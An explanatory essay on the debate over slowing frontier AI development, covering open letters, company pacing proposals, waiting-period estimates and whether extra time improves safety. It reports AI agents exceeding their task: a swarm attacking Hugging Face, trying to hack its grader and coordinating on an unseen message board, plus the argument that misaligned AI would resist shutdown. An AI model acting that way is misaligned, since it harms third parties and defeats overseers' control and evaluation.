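# Whether AI progress should be slowed, and how people who disagree about it should talk to each other

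## How slowing AI became a serious question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do most of that work. Their systems learn from enormous amounts of text and other data. This process, called training, takes a great deal of hardware at the frontier. The statistician William Fithian told Nautilus in the autumn of 2026 that OpenAI had probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model that September. Such models answer questions and write software. Increasingly, they also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

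Some people want frontier AI development to slow down or stop. A "slowdown" means any deliberate reduction in its speed, from a short delay to a ban. People have wanted one for many reasons, including lost jobs and propaganda, but this debate centres on existential risk, the chance of something that ends humanity or permanently ruins its long-term future.

The case for counting advanced AI among such risks starts with the systems several companies say they want to build, which would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Such a system would be very good at pursuing goals, but nobody has a dependable way to make it pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem. If the system's goal were somewhat wrong, it would have a reason to resist correction or shutdown, because it couldn't achieve that goal once switched off. The philosopher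 Nick Bostrom set out the argument at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, disagrees, arguing that superintelligent machines would have no intrinsic desire to preserve themselves. The usual reply is that they would not need one, since a machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running.

### Two communities and their overlap

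The people who have worried longest about this make up the existential-risk community, which consists of three overlapping groups. Effective altruists try to work out where money and careers do the most good. Rationalists belong to a movement that grew up around blogs about how to reason well. The third group is AI safety researchers, many of whom are also effective altruists or rationalists. The technical community of AI researchers and engineers is much larger, and most of its members do not work on existential risk.

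It is hard to say precisely how far the two overlap, because the evidence is mostly individual careers and personal accounts. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, joined the field in 2014 in the hope that AI would speed up medical research. By 2016 he was also working on its risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls facing the "haunting question" in those years of whether to work in the field at all. He later co-founded Anthropic, which builds frontier models. Funding also links the two. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder associated with effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology), led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021.

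The best source on friendships between AI safety and capabilities researchers is Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course and effects of AI. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarised objections to slowing AI listed by the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander. One was that campaigning for a slowdown would betray the people who work on AI capabilities, meaning those who make the systems more powerful. According to this objection, they were good friends of the safety community, and their goodwill helped ensure that AI companies took safety seriously. Grace disagreed with much of Alexander's list but not with this description, and she paused to greet her own friends in capabilities work. She also reported a common view that safety-minded people should take capabilities jobs, where they would learn useful things and could push their employers towards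 safer choices. Grace acknowledges that hers is one person's view of a large community, but it explains why the subject was awkward for people in these circles, since proposing to halt frontier AI meant proposing to halt the work of friends, and sometimes of an employer.

### From near-taboo to open letters

For years, hardly anyone in the existential-risk community proposed slowing AI. When Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter on the dangers of AI in January 2015, they asked for research into avoiding the pitfalls, not for a slowdown. Looking back in 2022, Grace had the impression that people worried about extinction had dismissed or ignored active slowdown as a strategy, although many of them thought it wrong to speed AI up. She acknowledged that some had planned to coordinate later, around the release of dangerous systems, and that others wanted to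 shift effort from riskier research to safer research. But she saw no one seriously considering whether to slow AI down right away, and under that name.

Some of the resistance rested on arguments, and Alexander's list of them included the worries that a slowdown would hold back careful developers and hand the lead to reckless ones, and that worldwide coordination was close to impossible. Grace suspected less respectable motives too. "Slow down AI" made people think of sabotage or terrorism, when it could equally mean lobbying companies to agree on shared rules for when to hold a model back. People who loved technology disliked siding with the Luddites. Some hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives, and others found building minds too interesting to give up. She based these guesses on conversations, not a survey. She had no strong view on whether any particular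 slowdown was wise, but she thought that a sensible first guess was "probably" and that the community had not thought the question through.

Her essay appeared on 22 December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the current boom in AI. The timing helped, and within months the question had moved beyond the community's private conversations. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. It eventually drew 31,810 signatures. The letter was written to appeal to more than just people who feared extinction. It raised propaganda and the automation of jobs before loss of control, and its footnotes cited Bostrom's book alongside work by critics of language models who had quite different concerns. The signatures also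 did not divide neatly between the two communities. The early signatories reported by The Decoder included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

Silicon Valley did not heed the call, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) later noted. Yet in May 2023 leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no request for a slowdown. For the next three years, many of the people who built frontier AI accepted the danger but did not accept a slowdown.

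### The October 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that was shorter than its 2023 letter but made a bigger demand. Signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The 2023 letter had proposed a halt with a minimum length, whereas the new statement tied the end of the prohibition to these conditions and set no date.

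The scope of the proposed prohibition depends on how superintelligence is defined, and the Future of Life Institute has published two definitions. In the institute's own account of the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, Hardin (2026) defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The preamble to the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* sets a higher bar, describing systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The difference hardly matters in a declaration of principle, but it would matter a good deal in a law, since a system could pass the lower bar some time before it passed the higher one.

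Supporters also disagreed about how to describe the document they had signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was not a ban, or even a moratorium in the usual sense, but a demand for adequate safety measures. The institute presented it as an alternative to slowing AI development, arguing that companies could keep building controllable tools for medicine, energy and other uses. That fairly describes the intent, but several frontier companies had made superintelligence their stated goal, and for them an open-ended prohibition would be a slowdown in any ordinary sense of the word.

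The statement's main novelty was the range of people who signed it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists alive, signed alongside Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama. Other signatories included five Nobel laureates, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and Prince Harry. *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement, described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety and put their number above 50,000 within weeks. The statement's own page has since shown 71,390 signatures, and the institute's main website 134,015.

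The institute released a poll of Americans with the statement. In it, 64% favoured holding off on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% favoured robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, then claimed that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The 95% appears to be everyone outside the 5%, which would include people who gave no opinion or wanted something much milder than a prohibition. The 64% figure is more relevant to the statement and is a clear majority, though the poll came from an interested party.

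### 2026: the companies change position

Few leaders of the frontier companies were ready to follow. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI, in which he wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he still kept his distance from "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often borrowed its language from religion or science fiction.

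On 28 July employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to slow AI if that became necessary. According to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), it had 1,134 signatures on the first day. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording, which is a reason not to treat the letter as a staff revolt against management. Still, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) observed that a cause once led by AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres now had company co-founders and chief scientists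 among its advocates.

That summer AI agents at more than one company attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, which did much to change minds. On 12 September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He was convinced by these incidents and by a sharp acceleration in AI progress since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the research that produces more capable AI systems, known as recursive self-improvement. He still argued that the pause sought by the signatories of 2023 had made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. Altman agreed that development needed to slow, and Berkowitz (2026) reported both men's positions in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* on the day the essay appeared.

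AI company leaders returned to the subject on 30 November, four years to the day after ChatGPT's release. Amodei proposed legislation to govern the pace of frontier AI, though he still called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman admitted in a post that this was not a natural position for him, since he loves technological acceleration (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Google DeepMind asked for strict limits the same day, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

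People can disagree about how much weight to give all this. Companies have commercial reasons to welcome rules that also bind their rivals, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* also pointed out that Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time only two weeks before. But both companies had by then delayed some of their own work for safety reasons, which is a greater sacrifice than publishing an essay. Governments had done less. Nautilus reported that autumn that the United States and China, home to the main developers, had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

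The companies' change of position also did not settle the matter among people who fear the worst from AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, had welcomed the July letter as the most important in years and said that it raised his hope of human survival. He was much less positive about Amodei's November essay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he called the safety standard that Anthropic holds up to the rest of the industry "woefully inadequate" and doubted that it justified Anthropic's own part in the race. Meanwhile, more than two dozen academics had published a plan for halting the training of new frontier models for about ten years. By December 2026, people who wanted AI to "slow down" could mean a delay of some weeks or a halt of about ten years.

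This history raises two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether a slowdown would work, and the other is how people who disagree about slowing AI should deal with one another. Alexander's old list of objections already mixed them together. His points about arms races and coordination concern the first question, which depends on what extra time would make possible, what would be lost by delaying and how rivals would respond. His point about friends in capabilities work concerns the second. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. A safety advocate can be convinced that frontier AI should stop and still think that a conversation with an engineer goes better if it begins with the safety testing they both want. Another advocate can expect a pause to backfire but believe that anyone who does want one should tell the engineer so at the start.

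## What slowing down can mean

In consecutive sentences of his November 2026 essay, Amodei rejected pausing AI development and then said it had to slow down. These positions are consistent because a pause is only one kind of slowdown. People who argue about "slowing AI" often have different kinds in mind without noticing. An engineer who opposes it may be picturing a ban on every new model, while a safety advocate who supports it may want a few more weeks of testing before each release, which the engineer would happily accept.

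Much of this confusion goes away once the person proposing a slowdown says what it restricts, whom it binds, what triggers it, how long it lasts, what ends it, and who enforces it.

### Five features of a slowdown

The developer of a frontier model obtains chips, trains the model on them, uses it inside the company and then releases it. A slowdown can act at any of these stages, and the dangers it can reduce depend on which one. If a government restricts only release, a company can still train a stronger model and use it to design the next one, so recursive self-improvement can continue out of public view. Restricting training prevents that but also leaves safety researchers without the stronger model to study. Limits on chips act earliest, and one proposal would allow only chips that can run finished models but cannot train new ones.

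A slowdown may bind one company, all the large developers in a country, or every country. Even within one country, lawmakers have to decide which developers count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI companies as companies, whatever models they build. They point out that a rule that covers models above a threshold of training computation can soon go out of date, and that a system's abilities now depend partly on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. Anthropic combined the two approaches in a framework published in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and that also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1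 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wanted to switch to thresholds based on capability later, since developers will probably need less computation over time to train a dangerous model.

Some slowdowns would start at once and others would wait for a trigger. In a conditional pause, a company or government promises to pause only if a stated event occurs, such as a model showing a dangerous capability or rivals agreeing to pause too. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop one version of the idea in 2023, described it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or further development if they are not ready. In Karnofsky's example, the capability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the safeguard prevents consumers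 from easily getting such help. The trigger can also be a stage in AI research. Scientific American reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked other companies to prepare a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors.

A slowdown can end on a set date or when a condition is met. With a date, everyone knows in advance how long the slowdown will last, but it may end before anyone has made AI safer. A condition avoids that problem, but if people can't agree on what evidence would satisfy it, a pause can become indefinite.

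The company itself, a group of companies, a government or the parties to a treaty can enforce a slowdown. A company that enforces its own promise can also withdraw it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, includes a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the third version of the company's safety policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about the risks.

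The table compares the main proposals on these five features.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Whom it binds | What triggers it | How long it lasts, and what ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI companies | Nothing; it starts at once | At least six months | The companies, or governments if they fail to act |
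| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | All developers | Nothing; it starts at once | No date; ends with scientific agreement on safety and strong public support | Not stated |
| If-then commitments, Carnegie Endowment | Release or further development of a model | Companies that adopt them, or that a regulator covers | A dangerous capability without matching safeguards | Until the safeguards are in place | The company or a regulator |
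| Three steps, Amodei, September 2026 | The rate of progress, within limits still to be agreed | Anthropic alone for the first step, then companies in democracies, then other countries | Not stated | Not stated | Evaluators inside companies would check; governments would support the limits |
| Waiting period, Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a new model to build later ones | Frontier companies | Completion of a much more capable model | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could extend it | A government agency |
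| Capability thresholds, Amodei, November 2026 | Training or deployment | Frontier companies | A model reaches a threshold and safety has not kept up | Until safety catches up | A government agency |
| Limits on superintelligence, OpenAI, November 2026 | Progress past successive capability thresholds | Frontier companies | A threshold, with no number given | Until the developer demonstrates enough safeguards | Not stated |

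### From a fixed pause to a conditional one

The March 2023 letter is the simplest of these proposals. Its signatories asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, starting immediately. They did not ask anyone to withdraw existing models or give up AI research in general. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly, but no pause followed.

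A short, fixed pause is easy to explain and fairly easy to check, and it gives companies little to manipulate. But the letter didn't say how to measure a model's power, and a developer can't be certain how powerful a model is until after training it, which is what the signatories wanted to stop. Lawmakers could have used the amount of computation as a stand-in, but that would have brought the problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

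A conditional pause starts later, if it starts at all. Until then, safety researchers can study stronger models, and companies can continue what they are already doing. A conditional pause should also attract wider support, because people who disagree about how near the danger is can still agree on what to do if it arrives. That may be why companies favored the idea. By 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this type, and sixteen companies had announced they would produce something similar.

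A conditional pause works only if somebody notices the trigger. Testers may miss a dangerous capability, or find it only after the company has been using the model internally for weeks, and a company that runs its own tests has a reason to set a high threshold for what counts as dangerous. The pause may also never slow anything, because a developer that prepares its safeguards in time doesn't have to stop. Supporters would call that a success, and for the danger in question it would be. But someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe would want development halted first and the conditions for resuming it set afterwards.

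### Amodei's two proposals

Amodei prefers the word "pacing", which means letting development continue at a rate tied to demonstrated safety. In September 2026 he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

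The first step is to place evaluators inside each frontier company. Amodei's example was METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could talk to employees directly. They would publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company could remove sensitive information. In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Such an agreement between competitors could violate antitrust law, so they would need an exemption from the US government. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei suggested that these might one day include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, though he thought this barely possible. He compared it to the SALT agreements, which limited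 nuclear missiles.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this step lets other people check what Anthropic is doing but doesn't slow Anthropic down, and that any slowing in the plan always depends on somebody else. That description is fair, but rivals would have little reason to honour a shared limit unless someone could check that the others were keeping to it, so the evaluators would be useful in the later steps.

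The November essay turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, gives the fullest account of them. The law would apply only to frontier companies. The first principle would require these companies to assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and to report serious incidents. The second would require government agencies or licensed outsiders to run tests covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could then block a release, a training run or an internal use if the risk was unacceptable. The third would extend embedded evaluators to every frontier company.

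The last two principles deal with speed more directly. The fourth is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to improve later frontier models. The fifth deals with capability thresholds. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as proposing that regulators slow development by "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach these thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. He prefers this to capping computing power and would let a qualified agency choose the thresholds.

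He proposed no values for them. If the agency sets a threshold far above current models, the fifth principle will restrict nobody for years. A threshold just above current models, combined with a safety standard that no company can meet, would impose the pause that Amodei calls infeasible and undesirable. Two lawmakers could vote for the same bill with these different outcomes in mind.

thezvi raises a different difficulty. He supports the requirement for audited risk assessments but asks who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough, and he doesn't see how to specify a report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He has a similar worry about testing. The major companies already test their models before release, so a law that requires tests adds little unless failing one has consequences. Amodei's answer is that regulators should be able to block models and that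 compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. He also wants any federal law to be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from liability for harm.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders want something stronger. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The same article acknowledges that Amodei's outline has more detail and more explicit limits than the proposals of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

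### OpenAI's limit relative to people

Altman and Brockman's post rests on two principles. The first is the limit on how capable superintelligence may be relative to people, and the second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The second is close to Amodei's fifth principle, but the first goes further than anything in his outline. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Solving alignment would therefore not be enough to remove the limit, though the limit could rise as confidence in safety methods increased and people became more capable.

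To say when a model has reached a threshold, companies need a shared measure, and OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose that a text contains N tokens (words or parts of words) and that the model gave probability p_i to the i-th token before seeing it. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i).

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, and has published its progress on the measure despite the commercial sensitivity. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure of capability.

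Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that improves smoothly as models get better. But it depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both. It also doesn't show by itself how a model compares with a person, which the first principle is supposed to limit. OpenAI wants the separate test for passing the first threshold to focus on how well people can keep track of what a model is doing (monitorability), because more capable models have proved harder to monitor.

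Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. They relied on standards shared among developers and gave government no specific role. NDTV Profit reported that Altman described the proposal as a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. So far they have proposed only that some limit should exist, which could lead to a strict slowdown or a very mild one.

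### How much time a waiting period buys

The waiting period is the only part of these proposals that includes numbers, so its possible effects can be estimated. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that makes later models more capable.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14-day waits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that six more generations of Anthropic's models would lead to an AI that the company could no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to about 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should have stopped. After reading about the 14 days, he thought 85 would have been a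 better figure than 50.

The legal waiting period would cause a much longer delay on the same assumptions. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 360 to 540 days, or roughly a year to a year and a half. An agency could also lengthen the wait, so the total delay could be longer.

All these totals assume that the waits run one after another and that each one delays the work that sets the pace of progress. Häggström acknowledged that he was being generous in assuming that no progress happened during the 14 days and that there was no buildup of overhang, the unused computing power or knowledge that allows a fast jump when a pause ends. He also thought that six generations might be far too many. But a company can keep working with its previous model and its human researchers while the new model waits. If the training run for the next model is already under way, the wait may not delay it.

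A simple calculation gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of w days, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken w/s days with the new one, so the time lost is w − w/s days per generation, and six times that over six generations. The speed-ups below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Wait per generation | New model makes research 1.5 times as fast | New model makes research twice as fast | No progress without the new model |
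|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 28 days | 42 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 180 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 180 days | 270 days | 540 days |

METR's findings suggest that the left-hand column is closer to the present. It estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of this to help from AI. Since that doubling took a year, the gain from one model to the next is probably smaller. On these figures, 84 days is too high an estimate for the voluntary wait, which might delay development by a month or less over six generations. The totals move towards those in the right-hand column as AI systems take over more of the research. A waiting period therefore delays development most in the situation that most worries Amodei, when each model does most of the work of building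 its successor.

Amodei calls the 14-day wait a "first small step" and an experiment, and he admits that it falls far short of what he wants in law. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and he argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting immediately on the next generation. The wait seems reasonable as a trial. A company has to decide which models count, keep them away from capabilities research and show that it has done so, and it is better to learn how before a law requires it. But the wait is a very weak way to gain time, and Häggström's complaint stands. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same, which is more about acting alone than about waiting periods.

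The legal version would also need careful wording. It applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant.

### Policies that are easy to mistake for a slowdown

Some supporters of a slowdown also favor several policies that don't change the speed of frontier AI development, or change it only as a side effect.

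Slowing down can mean just not speeding AI up. A researcher might turn down a job making models more capable, or a funder might refuse to pay for that work, while other people's work goes on as before. Not speeding up is harder to distinguish from slowing down when a company is at the front of the race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, because it gives rivals someone to chase. To stop speeding AI up, Anthropic might have to hold back models it could otherwise build or release, which would be slowing down in the full sense.

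Others would rather favour defensive technology, putting protections in place before the dangers they are meant to address. Anthropic's June framework had a separate part on investment in society's ability to withstand biological and cyber attacks. Such investment doesn't require anyone to train models more slowly, and it can even be a reason to go faster. OpenAI counts better defence against cyber threats among its reasons to keep building smarter AI, and Amodei expects well-made AI systems to be among the best protections against careless or malicious ones. An advocate of a slowdown can support all of this and still think defences will need more time than the current pace allows.

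A different approach is to regulate how people use AI. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, wants Congress to punish people who do harm with AI. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), writing for the firm in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, say that someone who commits fraud with an AI system has still committed fraud. The law would punish the fraudster, and the developer could keep training larger models. Rules about uses may still slow development as a side effect. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that they can be as burdensome as rules about models, because the cost of complying deters customers from adopting AI, which hurts the companies that build it. But nobody adopts such rules to gain time for safety work, and they do little about dangers that arise before a model has any customers. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents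 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

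## Would extra time make AI safer?

The argument for slowing frontier AI development has four premises.

1. At its present pace, frontier AI development carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. Extra time would lower that risk.
3. The reduction in risk is worth more than the delay costs.
4. Companies and governments can bring about a slowdown that gains the time.

The argument needs all four, and a person may accept them for one kind of slowdown and reject them for another. The first two concern safety, the third concerns what people lose by waiting, and the fourth is mostly about politics.

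It is possible to accept the first premise and reject the second. Suppose that researchers need another T years to learn how to build very capable AI safely, that such AI is A years away at the present pace, and that a slowdown adds d years. The slowdown then changes the outcome only if

A < T ≤ A + d.

If safety researchers would finish in time without a delay, they would succeed anyway. If they need more extra time than the delay provides, they still fail, only later. This is a simplification, because half-finished safety work can still limit the damage. But it helps explain why an optimist who thinks alignment is nearly solved and a pessimist who thinks it is a century away can both see little value in a one-year pause.

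### Is the present pace dangerous?

In 2023, defenders of the first premise relied mostly on theory. By the end of 2026, they could also point to AI agents that had gone beyond what they were authorised to do.

The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Amodei, OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the grader that evaluated their performance. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, recounts that for months OpenAI had been training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that it discovered this only after the attack. Nobody was hurt and the attack cost little money. Amodei worries about a swarm that is just as misaligned but more capable. He forecasts that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with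 a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would still be far from human extinction. He also refuses to treat the attack as one company's failure, since milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Sceptics can accept these facts but explain them differently. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto wrote that the year's hacks might come from an uncontrollable technology or from ordinary negligence across the industry. He thought the difference was irrelevant to his point about politics, but it matters a lot for a slowdown, because the two problems take different amounts of time to fix. A company can probably repair a leaky test environment in weeks or months. Nobody knows how long it would take to train agents that wouldn't attack Hugging Face even when they had the chance.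 Both explanations are probably partly right, since better isolation could have stopped the attack, but the agents also had to be disposed to try it. A company in a hurry is also more likely to be negligent, so negligence is a poor argument for not slowing down.

Grace has doubts about the theory behind the first premise, which she explained in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. She argued that an AI system can pursue a goal well enough to book an appointment without trying to maximise anything. Employers like workers who stick to their role, so companies have a reason to build AI that does the same. Systems that learn from many examples also tend to get subtle things right, as image generators do with faces, so they may learn human values better than anyone could write them down. The 2026 incidents weaken her point about roles, because OpenAI presumably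 wanted agents that stuck to their task, and its swarm of agents didn't. Her point about values is still open, because an agent that will cheat for a high score doesn't necessarily want to take over the world.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees, and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. They also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but they had little confidence in that conclusion because their understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto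 freno a la IA*, 2026).

There are good reasons to be cautious about the doubling:

- METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies.
- Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble real research. The earlier period that METR used for comparison may also have been unusually slow.
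- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, as they disclosed in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this on the ground that the details could give other developers a roadmap for going faster.
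- With public models alone, a sceptic can argue that there was one jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls this a valid claim, though he thinks the unreleased models refute it.

An outsider therefore has to take a good deal on trust. The finding is more credible because METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. The team also considered it very weak evidence when Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. In a separate evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

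This evidence supports a weaker claim than the first premise. Companies can't yet rely on their agents to stay within bounds, and at least one company is probably building stronger agents faster than it used to. Predicting a catastrophe still requires an argument about what much more capable systems would do. Expert opinion gives that argument a little support. Grace reported in 2022 that the median machine learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. We shouldn't rely heavily on these opinions, but a risk a tenth as large would still be serious.

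### What more time could do

Grace thought that delaying advanced AI could be well worth it, even on the pessimistic assumption that enormous efforts might gain only a couple of years. Safety research and policy work would continue during that time. Each year of delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, so the delay could help even if people used only a tiny fraction of them well. Relations between countries might improve enough to allow an agreement that is currently out of reach. Public opinion can also change quickly when evidence is pouring in, as it did in February 2020, and such a change might make a longer delay possible.

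She doubted that a couple of years was the longest possible delay. Regulation and public distaste have held back some technologies for much longer, including human cloning, which hardly anyone pursues anywhere. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide, which also shows how much harm a delay can do. She also didn't think regulators had to understand AI well to slow it down, since clumsy rules usually make things slower than people hoped.

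Grace shows that people could do many useful things with more time. Whether those things require a slowdown depends on the kind of work. A hundred engineers can find security flaws much faster than ten, and several teams can test the same model at once. Other research needs calendar time because each step depends on the result of the last. For example, researchers train a model, study how it goes wrong, change their method and train another.

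Suppose a research programme involves 18 months of steps that must be done in order and 18 months of work that teams can divide between them. One team would need 36 months, two teams 27 and ten teams about 20, but no number of teams could finish in less than 18. A company can hire people to get more of the divisible work done without slowing down, but the sequential work takes time however many people it hires.

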